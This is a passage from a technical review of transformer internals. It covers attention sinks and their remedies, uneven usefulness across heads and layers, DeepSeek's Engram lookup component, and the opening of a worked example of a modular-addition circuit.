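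A model can learn a way around this. Suppose the text starts with an extra token whose key scores 4 with almost any query. That token gets exp(4) / (exp(4) + 4), or about 0.93, of the weight, and each of the other four tokens gets 0.017. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the value at the first token as close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. If a real match scores 8, it gets 0.98 of the weight and the head works normally. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

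An engineer can get a similar effect by adding a term to the denominator that belongs to no token. With an extra exp(2), which is about 7.39, the four scores of 0 give

1 / (4 + 7.39) ≈ 0.09

each. The weights now add up to 0.35 instead of 1. If the model learned to lower all four scores to −5, they would add up to less than 0.004, and the head would be practically silent.

### StreamingLLM

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon while trying to make a chatbot run indefinitely without an ever-growing key-value cache. The obvious method, a sliding window that stores the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, failed. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Meta's Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a window of 1,024 tokens. When the team kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, perplexity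 was 5.40.

To test whether the meaning of a book's opening words still mattered 60,000 tokens later, the team replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity rose only to 5.60, which showed that the tokens mattered for their position rather than their meaning. Attention maps showed that in most layers of Llama-2-7B, the first token often received more than half of all the attention from a token 4,000 places later. A sliding window discards that first token and with it most of the softmax denominator. In the example above, removing the sink raises each of the other four weights from 0.017 to 0.25, so the head adds irrelevant values almost 15 times as strongly.

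The repair, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and uses a sliding window for the rest. It also numbers tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, StreamingLLM numbers them 0 to 6, so the distances between tokens never exceed those in training. The method requires no retraining. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in models from four families.

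StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the only other method with acceptable quality, which recomputes the whole window for every new token. It has no such speed advantage over a plain sliding window, but that method's output is useless. With StreamingLLM, Llama-2-70B correctly answered 91.4 per cent of the easier exam questions in a continuous stream, about the same as the 91.3 per cent it scored when it saw each question separately. With a plain window, it answered 0.1 per cent correctly.

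The method does not lengthen a model's memory, however. Xiao and colleagues gave a model a cache of 2,048 tokens and asked it about facts from earlier in a stream. Accuracy was 75 per cent when the fact was 1,840 tokens back and zero when it was 2,300 back. On questions about long stories, StreamingLLM scored 11.6, compared with 18.7 for cutting out the middle of the text, because StreamingLLM had lost the beginning of the prompt. Later methods give some heads a full cache and restrict the others to sinks and recent tokens.

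StreamingLLM is a good example of diagnosis, but the diagnosis may not have been necessary. Xiao and colleagues note that another group, led by Chi Han, reached a similar attention pattern at the same time through a theoretical study of why models fail on long texts. Engineers adopted StreamingLLM quickly. According to *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account by MIT HAN Lab, the group behind the method, Intel had built it into its software by October 2023, Hugging Face by December and NVIDIA by January 2024.

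The team suspected that ordinary models need four sinks because their training texts do not all start with the same token, so they trained a 160-million-parameter model with one learned "sink token" at the start of every text. With only that token and a sliding window, its perplexity was 18.01. An ordinary model of the same size had 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with four.

### Massive activations

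*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identified much of the mechanism behind attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, a typical activation in the residual stream has a magnitude of about 0.2, but up to four have magnitudes in the hundreds or thousands, the largest about 2,600. These massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and barely change until layer 30.

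The team set these four numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 per cent to 37. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. When the team instead set the four numbers to their averages over other texts, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent. The model therefore depends on these numbers, although they carry no information about the text. They work like a bias, which is the same for every input.

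A massive activation can turn a token into a sink because of the rescaling step before each attention block. In the Llama models, this step divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose a stream has 4,096 entries, two of which are 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest about 0.2. The root mean square is about 47, so the large entries become about 55 and 32 and the rest about 0.004. This erases almost everything that distinguished the token, so its key and value are nearly the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found that queries tend to have slightly positive scores with such keys and negative scores with most others, so softmax gives the sink most of the weight. In these models, a head with nothing to retrieve therefore adds a nearly constant vector instead of zero.

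*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations one step further back, to a single entry in the input to one particular MLP that controls whether they appear. Once that entry passes a threshold, the MLP's output is approximately a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

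Such large numbers cause problems in low-precision arithmetic. Engineers often quantise a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Eight bits can represent 256 levels. If the levels have to cover everything from −2,600 to 2,600, they are about 20 apart, and every number between −10 and 10, which includes nearly all of the stream, rounds to zero. If the largest number were 10, the levels would be only about 0.08 apart. Engineers can use separate scales or extra bits for the outliers, but this complicates the software and reduces the savings.

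Very large numbers can also exceed the range of a format such as float16, which uses 16 bits and goes up to about 65,500. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded this limit, which produced infinite values when people ran the model and invalid gradients when they trained it further.

Sun and colleagues reasoned that a model uses massive activations to build a constant, and would not need them if it were given that constant directly. They gave each head a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ that belong to no token. The head scores k′ as it does any other key and includes v′ in its weighted sum. They trained a standard version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, a version with a sink token, and a version with the extra keys and values. All three performed equally well, but only the third had no massive activations.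 A sink token therefore makes streaming easier but does not remove the massive activations that make quantisation difficult. The experiment used only a small model.

### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as Xiao and colleagues' paper, reported that some patches in these models have unusually large activations, mostly in plain background such as empty sky. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches for internal computations. These activations spoil the maps people use to locate objects, because parts of the background light up for no visible reason.

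In this case the diagnosis clearly came first, and their remedy was to add a few learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The large activations disappeared from the patches, and the maps became smooth. The models also set a new record among self-supervised vision models (trained without human labels) on tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image.

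Darcet and colleagues' explanation that registers collect information about the whole image has held up less well than the remedy itself. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's activations, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 other images. Classification accuracy stayed at 87.0 per cent in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in the three smaller ones. At least for classification, registers seem to be one more way to supply a constant. They also attract attention. In the last layer of the largest model, most of it went to one of the four registers, so the sink had moved to a place where it did no damage.

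If registers only have to hold large activations, models may not need to be trained with them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds a register to a trained model and shifts the activations of the neurons responsible for the outliers onto it. One such register is enough, and adding more makes a negligible difference. In a model trained with four registers, a single constructed token could reproduce most of their combined effect. Training with registers adds so little compute, though, that designers have had little reason to stop. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four by default.

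### A learned term in the denominator

The idea of changing softmax is slightly older than StreamingLLM. In *Attention Is Off By One*, published in July 2023, the software developer Evan Miller argued that attention contains a mathematical mistake, because it forces every head to contribute even when it has nothing to add. He proposed adding 1 to softmax's denominator, which he hoped would remove the outliers that make quantisation difficult. He did not test the change and invited others to do so.

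Xiao and colleagues tried it a few weeks later in one of their 160-million-parameter models, and it helped only partly. Perplexity was 19.90 with one initial token in the cache and reached 18.01 only with four, so the model was evidently still using ordinary tokens as sinks. One possible reason is that a fixed 1 is too small, so a head can bring its output close to zero only if all its other scores are well below zero.

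OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, let each head learn the size of the term. The weight on token j is

exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s_i)),

where s_j is the token's score and b is a learned number. Miller's version is the case b = 0, and the example with exp(2) is the case b = 2. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one 21 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which means that each layer contains many alternative MLPs and runs only a few for each token, so they use just 5.1 and 3.6 billion parameters at a time. With 36 layers of 64 heads, the larger model needs only 2,304 of these learned numbers.

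OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the learned term allows a head to pay no attention to any token. It does not compare the models with versions that lack the term. Nor does it report how much attention the first token receives, or how the term affects loss or performance on long texts. One plausible benefit is that heads can still use the term when the first token is out of reach. In alternate layers, heads can see only the latest 128 tokens, so in longer texts they cannot use the first token as a sink.

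MIT HAN Lab writes that the card explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, but the card only calls the term "similar to" off-by-one attention and attention sinks, and cites work on both. OpenAI's engineers clearly knew the diagnosis, and the term is a remedy that follows from it, but the card does not record what prompted them to add it. The lab also speculates that the term helped OpenAI store most of the weights in about four bits each. This is uncertain too, because the four-bit format applies to weights, and massive activations are a problem mainly for quantising activations.

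The lab points out that its own sink token has a key, so the token's score can vary from query to query, while the learned term b is the same for every query a head processes. The head can still vary how much it contributes, but only by raising or lowering its scores for real tokens.

### A gate on the output

Alibaba's Qwen team published a different solution in May 2025. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, leave softmax as it is and multiply the head's output by a gate:

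y′ = y ⊙ σ(W x).

Here y is the output of the head, x is the rescaled stream at the current token, W is a learned matrix and σ again keeps each number between 0 and 1. A gate value of 0.05 lets through 5 per cent of the corresponding entry in y. The attention weights still add up to one, but they no longer have to go somewhere harmless, because the gate can block whatever the head retrieves. The gate can also block some entries and pass others, which a term in the denominator cannot do.

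The team compared over 30 variants, mainly in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters (2.5 billion in use at a time) trained on 400 billion tokens. The table shows some of these variants. Its largest-activation column gives the maximum in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Variant | Attention on first token (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
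| Separate gate for every output entry | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate value per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gate values for all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |

The best variant almost eliminated the sink and lowered the loss by about 0.045. It added 201 million parameters, but these do not explain the gain, because when the team used the same number for more attention heads, perplexity fell only to 5.953. The version with one gate value per head added just 1.6 million parameters and did nearly as well.

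Most of the table suggests that something other than the loss of the sink improved the models. Gating the values gave more than three-quarters of the best variant's improvement in perplexity, although the first token still received 30 per cent of the attention. A gate whose values could not fall below 0.5 gave almost half of the improvement and hardly affected the sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the nonlinearity that the gate adds. Without a gate, a head multiplies by its value matrix and then by its output matrix with nothing nonlinear in between, and two such steps can do no more than a single matrix. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions.

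The table also qualifies the account by Sun and colleagues, because a model can evidently form sinks without massive activations. Gating the values reduced these activations to about an eighth of their former size but still left a substantial sink.

Gating had a clearer effect on training stability. Higher learning rates can make training more effective, but they can also make it break down. At a learning rate of 0.008, an ordinary 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to train on a trillion tokens. With a gate, the same model reached a perplexity of 7.08, while the ordinary one reached 7.36 at a lower rate. The team suggests that gating stabilizes training because smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. In a 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with and without the gate, using the same settings, the gate lowered perplexity only from 6.18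 to 6.13.

Gating helped much more on texts longer than those the models had trained on. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the gated and ordinary models scored 79.8 and 79.5 on RULER, a test of long-context skills. The team then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they encode position, without further training. At that length the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a learned sink works poorly when the position encoding changes, but say they have no rigorous theory of this.

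In the Qwen team's work, the finding about attention sinks was mostly an explanation after the fact. The team wanted to know what gates contribute, because earlier designs had introduced them together with other changes. In one of those designs, the gate was meant to choose between experts, but most of the benefit remained when there was only one expert. After finding the best position for a gate, the team measured attention on the first token to help explain the result.

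Two years earlier, a team at Qualcomm had traced outliers to attention heads that were learning to output almost nothing, and had added a similar gate to make models easier to quantise. Miller praised their analysis but rejected the gate as a needlessly resource-intensive fix for a missing 1. Qiu and colleagues call the Qualcomm study the work most closely related to theirs and note that it covered encoder models such as BERT, an older language model from Google. Interpretability research therefore produced a working gate first, but the gate spread to large language models, including Qwen3-Next, which uses it in its full-attention layers, because trials showed that it improved training.

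### Are sinks a defect?

Much of the engineering literature treats sinks as a fault. They make compression harder, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) notes that they distort analyses that use attention weights to explain a model's behaviour. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) adds that they can make a model use its context less effectively.

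Small models can also work without attention sinks. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) replaced softmax with "softpick", which lets attention weights be exactly zero and doesn't require them to add up to one. Their models with 340 million parameters had no sinks, matched softmax models on standard benchmarks and did better after quantisation, especially at very low precision.

Others argue that sinks are useful. Mixing across many attention layers could make the tokens' streams too similar to tell apart. A 2025 study by Barbero and colleagues, summarised by MIT HAN Lab, found that sinks slow this process. When the researchers changed one token, the change spread less through a model with a sink than through one without. They also found sinks in 80 per cent of the attention heads of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, which would be surprising if sinks were an accident of training.

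*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary* proves that softmax attention cannot solve a task in which the right behaviour depends on whether a trigger token is present, unless it forms a sink. One-layer models trained on the task put nearly all their attention on the first token when there was no trigger. But the proof applies only to softmax, and according to the paper, sinks do not appear in gated attention or in models based on Mamba.

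These findings are compatible because a head needs a way to contribute nothing, and in an ordinary transformer a sink provides it. That explains why removing the massive activations from a finished model destroys its performance, while a model trained with a gate from the beginning does very well with almost no sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes this as an accidental mixture of experts, in which the sink switches heads on and off. One drawback is that a fixed subset of heads may end up contributing most of the layer's output. The harm from sinks also seems to be limited in normal use. Qiu and colleagues found almost no difference between models with and without sinks on texts no longer than those in training.

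A gate may not replace everything sinks do. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks that look alike on an attention map may perform different computations. Some suppress a head's output, and others collect information and share it with many tokens. A gate would replace only the suppression, so a model might still need something like a register to share information.

Sinks also form in different ways in different models. The study of GPT-2 identified the components that produce its sink, but each of them is absent from some other model that still has sinks. A repair aimed at one of these components might therefore work in GPT-2 and fail elsewhere. Gates and learned denominators are safer choices because they give the head another way to contribute little to the output, regardless of how a sink would have formed in a particular model.

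## Uneven work across heads and layers

A gate or a learned denominator lets a head contribute nothing when it has nothing to retrieve. Even in models without either, some heads and layers matter far more than others. Engineers who can identify the less useful ones can give them smaller caches, delete them, or look for a training method that makes better use of them.

Researchers do this mainly with two kinds of measurement. Ablation means removing a part of a trained model and measuring the damage, for example by setting one head's output to zero or letting the stream skip a layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in 2020, turns the stream partway through a model into a prediction. It compares the stream after, say, layer 10 with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, as the model itself does after its last layer. As Zhang and colleagues explain,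 this is possible because the stream is a sum to which each layer only adds. In the invented model that completes "Paris is in", the lens might give "France" a probability of 0.02 after the first layer and 0.7 after the second. The usual measure of how far an early prediction q is from the final prediction p is the KL divergence,

Σ p(token) log( p(token) / q(token) ),

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as q gives less probability to the tokens that p favours.

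Both measurements can underestimate how much a head or layer contributes. If two heads do the same job, deleting either one changes little, even though deleting both would break the model. A layer may also do necessary work that comparing its output with the vocabulary vectors does not reveal.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that let a model find one fact in a long text. They knew about induction heads and thought this kind of copying might have special heads too. They hid a sentence (the "needle"), such as one saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text. They then asked the model a question that only the needle answers.

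The team counted a head as copying a token from the needle if, while the model was answering, the head gave that token its largest attention weight and the model produced the same token next. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. The team averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model.

In every model tested, from four families, only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads had a retrieval score above 0.1, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, brought every model below 50 per cent on the needle test, while disabling random heads did much less damage. With some retrieval heads disabled, a model's answer might include the sandwich from the needle but omit the park. With all of them disabled, the model fluently recommended going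 to the beach instead. In such failures, the remaining retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink, as one would expect if they had found nothing to copy.

Disabling retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about news articles by up to 23.1 per cent and damaged step-by-step reasoning, which requires a model to refer back to the question repeatedly. It hardly affected answers that a model gave directly from its training. Wu and colleagues concluded that anyone compressing the key-value cache should take these heads into account, since methods like StreamingLLM discard the text these heads retrieve.

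### Full caches for only some heads

Six months later, *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) put this advice into practice. Two of the researchers had worked on the retrieval-head study, and one of them, Guangxuan Xiao, had also led the work on StreamingLLM. DuoAttention keeps the whole cache for retrieval heads and only sinks and recent tokens for the rest, called streaming heads.

To tell the two apart, the team did not use the retrieval score. They gave each head a number α between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its output:

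α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (attention to sinks and recent tokens only).

Every α starts at 1. Training adjusts only the α's, not the model's own weights, to minimise the squared change in the model's final activations plus 0.05 times the sum of the α's. The second term pushes each α towards zero, so an α stays high only where restricting the head would alter the output. Most words in ordinary text can be predicted from the last few sentences, so they would not show which heads look further back. The training texts therefore contain ten random sequences of 32 words, which the model must repeat at the end. Training takes 2,000 steps and several hours on eight GPUs. Engineers then choose a cut-off and give full caches to the heads whose α is above it.

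The saving is easy to calculate. In many newer models, a group of heads shares one set of keys and values, and DuoAttention treats the group as one key-value head. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and two bytes per number. Every token then takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

where the first 2 is for keys and values. For 100,000 tokens, that makes 13.1 gigabytes. If half of the 256 key-value heads keep everything, they need 6.55 gigabytes. If the other half store 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones, as in the team's long-text tests, they need only about 0.02 gigabytes, however long the text. The total is 6.57 gigabytes.

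These are the dimensions of Llama-3-8B. The team found that half of that model's heads needed full caches. In Llama-2-7B, whose heads do not share keys and values, full caches for a quarter of the heads were enough. The table gives the largest gains on each model.

| Model | Heads with a full cache | Memory reduction | Speed-up in generating text | Speed-up in reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
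| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 2.55× | 2.18× | 1.73× |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 1.67× | 1.50× | 1.63× |

The memory reductions fall short of 4× and 2× because DuoAttention does not shrink the model's weights, which also take up memory. When the team also stored the weights in 8 bits and the cache in 4 bits, Llama-3-8B could hold 3.3 million tokens on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

The larger Llama-3-70B performed almost as well with half its cache as with all of it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 79.38 to 79.35 per cent, and its score on a set of programming problems fell from 47.9 to 47.1 per cent. StreamingLLM with the same amount of cache scored 5.6 per cent on the programming problems.

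DuoAttention is a clear case of diagnosis, since the finding located the heads that need a full cache. However, choosing heads by their attention patterns worked markedly worse than measuring how the output changed when the team restricted the heads. The plan for *DuoAttention* therefore came from an observation about what heads do, but the team chose the heads using an optimisation that would have worked without any account of their function.

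According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), the copying score can also miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for instance to paraphrase a passage, and the heads it finds generalise poorly to other domains. DuoAttention might share some of this weakness because it also learns from word-for-word copying. But it matched full attention on most of 14 tasks with natural long texts, so the weakness does not seem severe.

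### Removing whole layers

A transformer's layers differ at least as much as its heads. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that if a block of layers barely changes the stream, one could delete the block and connect the layers on either side. They mention studies with the logit lens as strong hints that such blocks exist. To find them, they compared the stream x entering a block with the stream y leaving it:

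d = (1/π) arccos( x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) ).

A distance of 0.1 means the block turned the stream by 18 degrees. The team deleted the block with the smallest distance and then "healed" the model by training it briefly on at most 328 million tokens.

The models' MMLU scores barely changed until the team had removed a large fraction of the layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came once 45 to 55 per cent of the layers were gone in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and about 20 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen models. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so it could lose about 32 of them, along with their weights and their share of the cache, and still score well on MMLU.

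Llama-2-70B got worse at other tasks as soon as the team removed any layers, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The loss on ordinary web text also rose steadily with each layer removed, even after healing. A developer who tested the smaller model only on exam questions would therefore badly overestimate how many layers it could spare. To check whether maths scores fell because the problems require a model to write many tokens before it answers, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning for MMLU questions. Its score held up about as well as it had without the written reasoning. They therefore suspect that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

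After healing, removing the deepest layers except the last one worked nearly as well as using the distance measurement to choose which layers to remove. Without healing, it did much worse, so the measurement is useful mainly to people who cannot retrain the model at all.

There is a further problem with scoring layers one by one. If Δ(A) is the rise in loss from removing the set of layers A, then in general

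Δ(A and B together) ≠ Δ(A) + Δ(B),

because removing A changes the input to every later layer. Engineers have responded with elaborate searches for the best combination to remove. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that the set-up used to calibrate the search matters more than the search method. If that is right, "redundant" describes a layer only relative to certain data and a certain measure of damage.

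DuoAttention and layer removal both reduce the resources a trained model uses, and at best the model performs as well as before. Better performance for the same compute would require training a new model to make use of layers that would otherwise contribute little.

### What the later layers do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined this problem in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems. They divided the size of each layer's output by the size of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the model and recovered only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it. Later layers could compensate by producing larger outputs, but standard training penalises the large weights this would require.

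The team then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those contributions a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little and had almost no effect on tokens further on, but it damaged the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an earlier one did. The logit lens showed the same division, as predictions started to approach the final one around the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and doesn't compute intermediate results that other layers build on.

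The researchers found no tendency for models to use more of their depth on questions that require more steps or on more difficult maths, as would be expected if depth allowed a model to build one result on another. They also used linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

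This seems to conflict with the view that deep layers are important for reasoning, but the two can be compatible. Solving a maths problem may depend on getting each next token exactly right even if no late layer carries out a separate step of the argument. The experiments also differ, since skipping one layer is much milder than deleting thirty. Many of the measurements by Csordás and colleagues come from only 10 or 20 examples.

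As a possible remedy, the researchers tested MoEUT, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, so that whatever it learns for an early step is also available for a later one. A version with 244 million parameters used more of its depth on artificial maths problems. But on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, it got only 36 per cent right, compared with 41 per cent for an ordinary transformer. When the researchers trained both models to predict only the answers and not the questions, MoEUT got 63 per cent right and the ordinary transformer 48 per cent. Even ordinary transformers used more depth for later steps when trained from scratch on these problems. What a model is trained to predict may therefore matter as much as its architecture.

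Csordás and colleagues also suggest that the residual stream may be too narrow, since late layers that work independently need all their information to be in it at once. Some models from 2026 replace the single stream with four parallel branches and learn how strongly to connect them. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) use such a design in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, but they cite its superior performance as the reason. The narrowness of an ordinary stream might help explain that performance after the fact.

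### Engram, a lookup table for phrases

The main proposal from Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University is a component called Engram. They argue that transformers waste their early layers on recognising fixed phrases. Their example comes from an interpretability study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who translated a model's activations into words. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the activations in the first two layers stood for Wales, a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 they stood for a royal title, and only in layer 6 for Diana. A lookup table could supply the same information in one step.

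Engram does the following at every token:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple".
2. It applies eight hash functions to each of these sequences. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns a sequence into a row number. Engram reads a learned vector from each row. Different sequences can land on the same row, but they are unlikely to do so in all eight tables.
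3. It joins the vectors and computes a key k and a value v from them. It then compares the key with the current stream h to get a gate, α = σ( h · k / √d ), where h and k are rescaled and d is the number of entries in each.
4. It multiplies v by α, applies a short convolution, and adds the result to the stream.

The gate is necessary because the table contains the same vector for a phrase regardless of context. In a story about a pub called the Princess of Wales, the vector for the royal title would fit badly, and the gate could keep most of it out.

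A lookup reads the same number of rows however big the table is, so adding rows takes more memory but almost no extra computation. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the rows before the layer needs them. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in the server's main memory instead of on the GPU, which slowed text generation by less than 3 per cent.

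To test whether the table improves a model, the researchers compared it with the most obvious alternative, using the same parameters for more experts. Their baseline, MoE-27B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 experts to choose from in each layer. Engram-27B has 55 and uses the freed 5.7 billion parameters for the table. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters in total, use 3.8 billion per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

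| Test | MoE-27B | Engram-27B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Loss on the Pile (lower is better) | 1.960 | 1.950 |

The largest gain in the table is in reasoning, and PopQA hardly changed, though one would expect a lookup table to help most with facts. Engram also helped with long texts. The team took an Engram model from slightly earlier in training, when its loss equalled that of the finished MoE-27B, and extended both models' context to 32,000 tokens. On a test with several needles to find, the Engram model scored 97.0 and MoE-27B scored 84.2. With a single needle, the Engram model did slightly worse, scoring 97.6 against 100.

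### Did the internal analysis guide Engram's design?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to Engram making the model effectively deeper, and they support this with two measurements from the trained models. Under the logit lens, the early layers of Engram-27B were closer to the final prediction than those of MoE-27B. They also used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in two layers. By this measure, layer 5 of Engram-27B was most similar to about layer 12 of MoE-27B.

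Cheng and colleagues overstate the second result when they say it "confirms" their explanation. A table indexed by the last two or three words can directly supply good guesses about the next word, so the logit lens would show earlier convergence even if the later layers did nothing new. The resemblance between layers is also only correlational evidence. A more direct test would be to train an Engram model with several fewer layers and see whether it still matched MoE-27B.

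These measurements came too late to shape the design. The team chose the size and position of the tables by training smaller models and comparing their losses. The loss was lowest when the tables, rather than experts, held about 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. In a 12-layer test model, the loss was 1.808 without Engram and 1.770 with one Engram module in layer 2, the best single position. Layer 1 was worse because attention has not yet run there, so the gate has no information about the context. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly more, to 1.768. The larger model has Engram in layers 2 and 15, positions that also had to allow enough time to fetch the rows.

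Earlier interpretability work may have had more influence. It provided the stated motivation and suggested putting a table of short word sequences near the start of the model, which the trials supported. But such tables are much older than transformers, and several groups had already added them to language models. The finding about early layers was at most an inspiration, and the account of extra depth is an explanation after the fact.

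### Using Engram's gate to save memory

Engram has since gone into large models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Gate Decide* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has it in layers 2 and 15 and that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar component in layer 2. When they set DeepSeek's tables to zero, the model's PopQA score fell by 36.8 points from about 52. The model evidently keeps many of its facts in the tables, but this ablation doesn't measure how much the tables improve the model, because a model trained without them would have stored facts elsewhere. Engram-27B beat its counterpart on PopQA by only 0.2 points.

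The tables take up 203 gigabytes, which is a strong reason to store them in fewer bits. Recommendation systems, which also use huge tables, usually store the most frequently used rows most precisely. Chen and colleagues found that this worked worse than choosing those rows at random. This is because the model multiplies each retrieved vector by the gate, so errors in common phrases hardly reach the stream, while errors in rare names do. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

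Their method, GateRQ, first reads a version of each row with about one bit per number. This crude version gives almost the same gate as the original, with a correlation of at least 0.989. GateRQ then fetches more precise data only for the lookups where the gate and the size of the retrieved vector indicate that errors would matter most. On DeepSeek's model, this cut the tables' memory use on each GPU from 23.6 to 3.0 gigabytes and let the server process 11 to 31 per cent more text. The model's PopQA score fell by about one point when GateRQ read an average of 1.5 bits per number.

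Like DuoAttention, GateRQ saves memory on a finished model, but its internal measurement is the gate, a working component that runs with every lookup, so its contribution is easy to isolate. Chen and colleagues replaced the gate with random choice, row frequency or each row's average gate value, using the same number of bits, across two models and several ways of encoding the tables. The gate did better in all 36 comparisons on PopQA.

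## Arithmetic circuits as a guide to design

DuoAttention and GateRQ required knowing which heads or lookups mattered, but not how the model computed its answers. A more ambitious hope is to decode a whole algorithm inside a network and use it to build a better model. Arithmetic is a good test because the correct answers are never in doubt, and because researchers have decoded, in almost complete detail, at least one network that does addition.

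### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37.

The network had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle:

1. The starting vector for a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so 113 lands on the same point as 0, and 150 on the same point as 37.
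2. The attention block and the MLP combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the identities
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the last matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

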